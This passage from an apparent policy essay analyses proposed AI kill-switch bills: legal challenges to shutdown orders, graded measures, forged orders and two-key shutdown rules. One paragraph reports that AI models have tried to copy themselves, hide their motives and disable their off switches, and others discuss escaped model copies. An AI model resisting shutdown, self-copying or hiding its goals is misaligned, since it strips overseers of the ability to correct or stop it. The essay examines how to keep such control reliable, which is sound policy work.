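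Broader grounds for a shutdown make it easier for a government to use the power against a company it dislikes. The Trump administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic when it issued the June order, so the concern is realistic whatever the motive was in that case. As a safeguard, the bill would let a company challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue. The company would also have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply, with silence counting as a refusal. But that request would not suspend the order, and the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while it heard that case. A company could therefore be offline for weeks even if it eventually won.

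A time limit would deal with this better. US surveillance law lets the attorney general approve urgent wiretaps in national security cases without a judge, but requires an application to a court within seven days. A shutdown order could likewise take effect immediately and expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. The government could still act quickly, but it would have to present evidence before an innocent company suffered severe damage.

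TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a government-ordered shutdown raises questions about whether business customers could keep operating, and Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Graded measures address much of this concern. Officials could suspend a model's ability to run programs on the internet while it continued to summarise patients' notes, if the company had built its systems to separate the two. The Lieu-Moran bill would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but it does not exempt hospitals or guarantee them notice. Graded measures help little against an escaped copy, because slowing the official service does not affect the copy.

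A shutdown switch could also become a target. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) puts the case against the bill most strongly. An intruder who could trigger a shutdown might cut off thousands of organisations from a model at once, perhaps while they were using it to fight an attack. Most of that danger already exists for hosted models, since a provider can switch off its service today and an intruder in its control plane might do the same. The bill would let officials send an order to the company rather than operate a switch themselves. This creates a different weakness, because a criminal could forge an order and rush staff into obeying it. Companies would need a way to verify orders without relying on email or a phone number in the message.

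The model may also resist shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable their off switches. A switch that runs on machines the model can reach is therefore unreliable, and a separate system or a physical disconnection is safer. The Lieu-Moran bill requires the department to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns and verify compliance after an order, but it does not require a drill beforehand. This fits Colgan and colleagues' main criticism of current proposals, that they focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

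Kennedy would let companies decide when to shut down their systems. Companies understand their systems best and can act within minutes, but they lose money and customers by shutting down. Lieu and Moran would also give the power to a cabinet secretary, who has no such commercial interest but does have political ones. The secretary would have to consult two other officials but would not need their agreement.

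Requiring two people to agree need not slow a shutdown much. Suppose three people hold keys and any two can order a shutdown. If each is unreachable 10% of the time, at least two are available 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a single key-holder. If each has a 1% chance of being corrupt or deceived, the chance that at least two are is about 0.03%. The two-key rule therefore makes key-holders more likely to be available and less likely to order a shutdown wrongly, as long as the three people fail independently. Three officials who owe their jobs to the same president would not be independent, and neither would three engineers reading the same falsified logs. A company executive, a government official and a judge on call would make a better group, especially if each had a separate source of information about what the model was doing.
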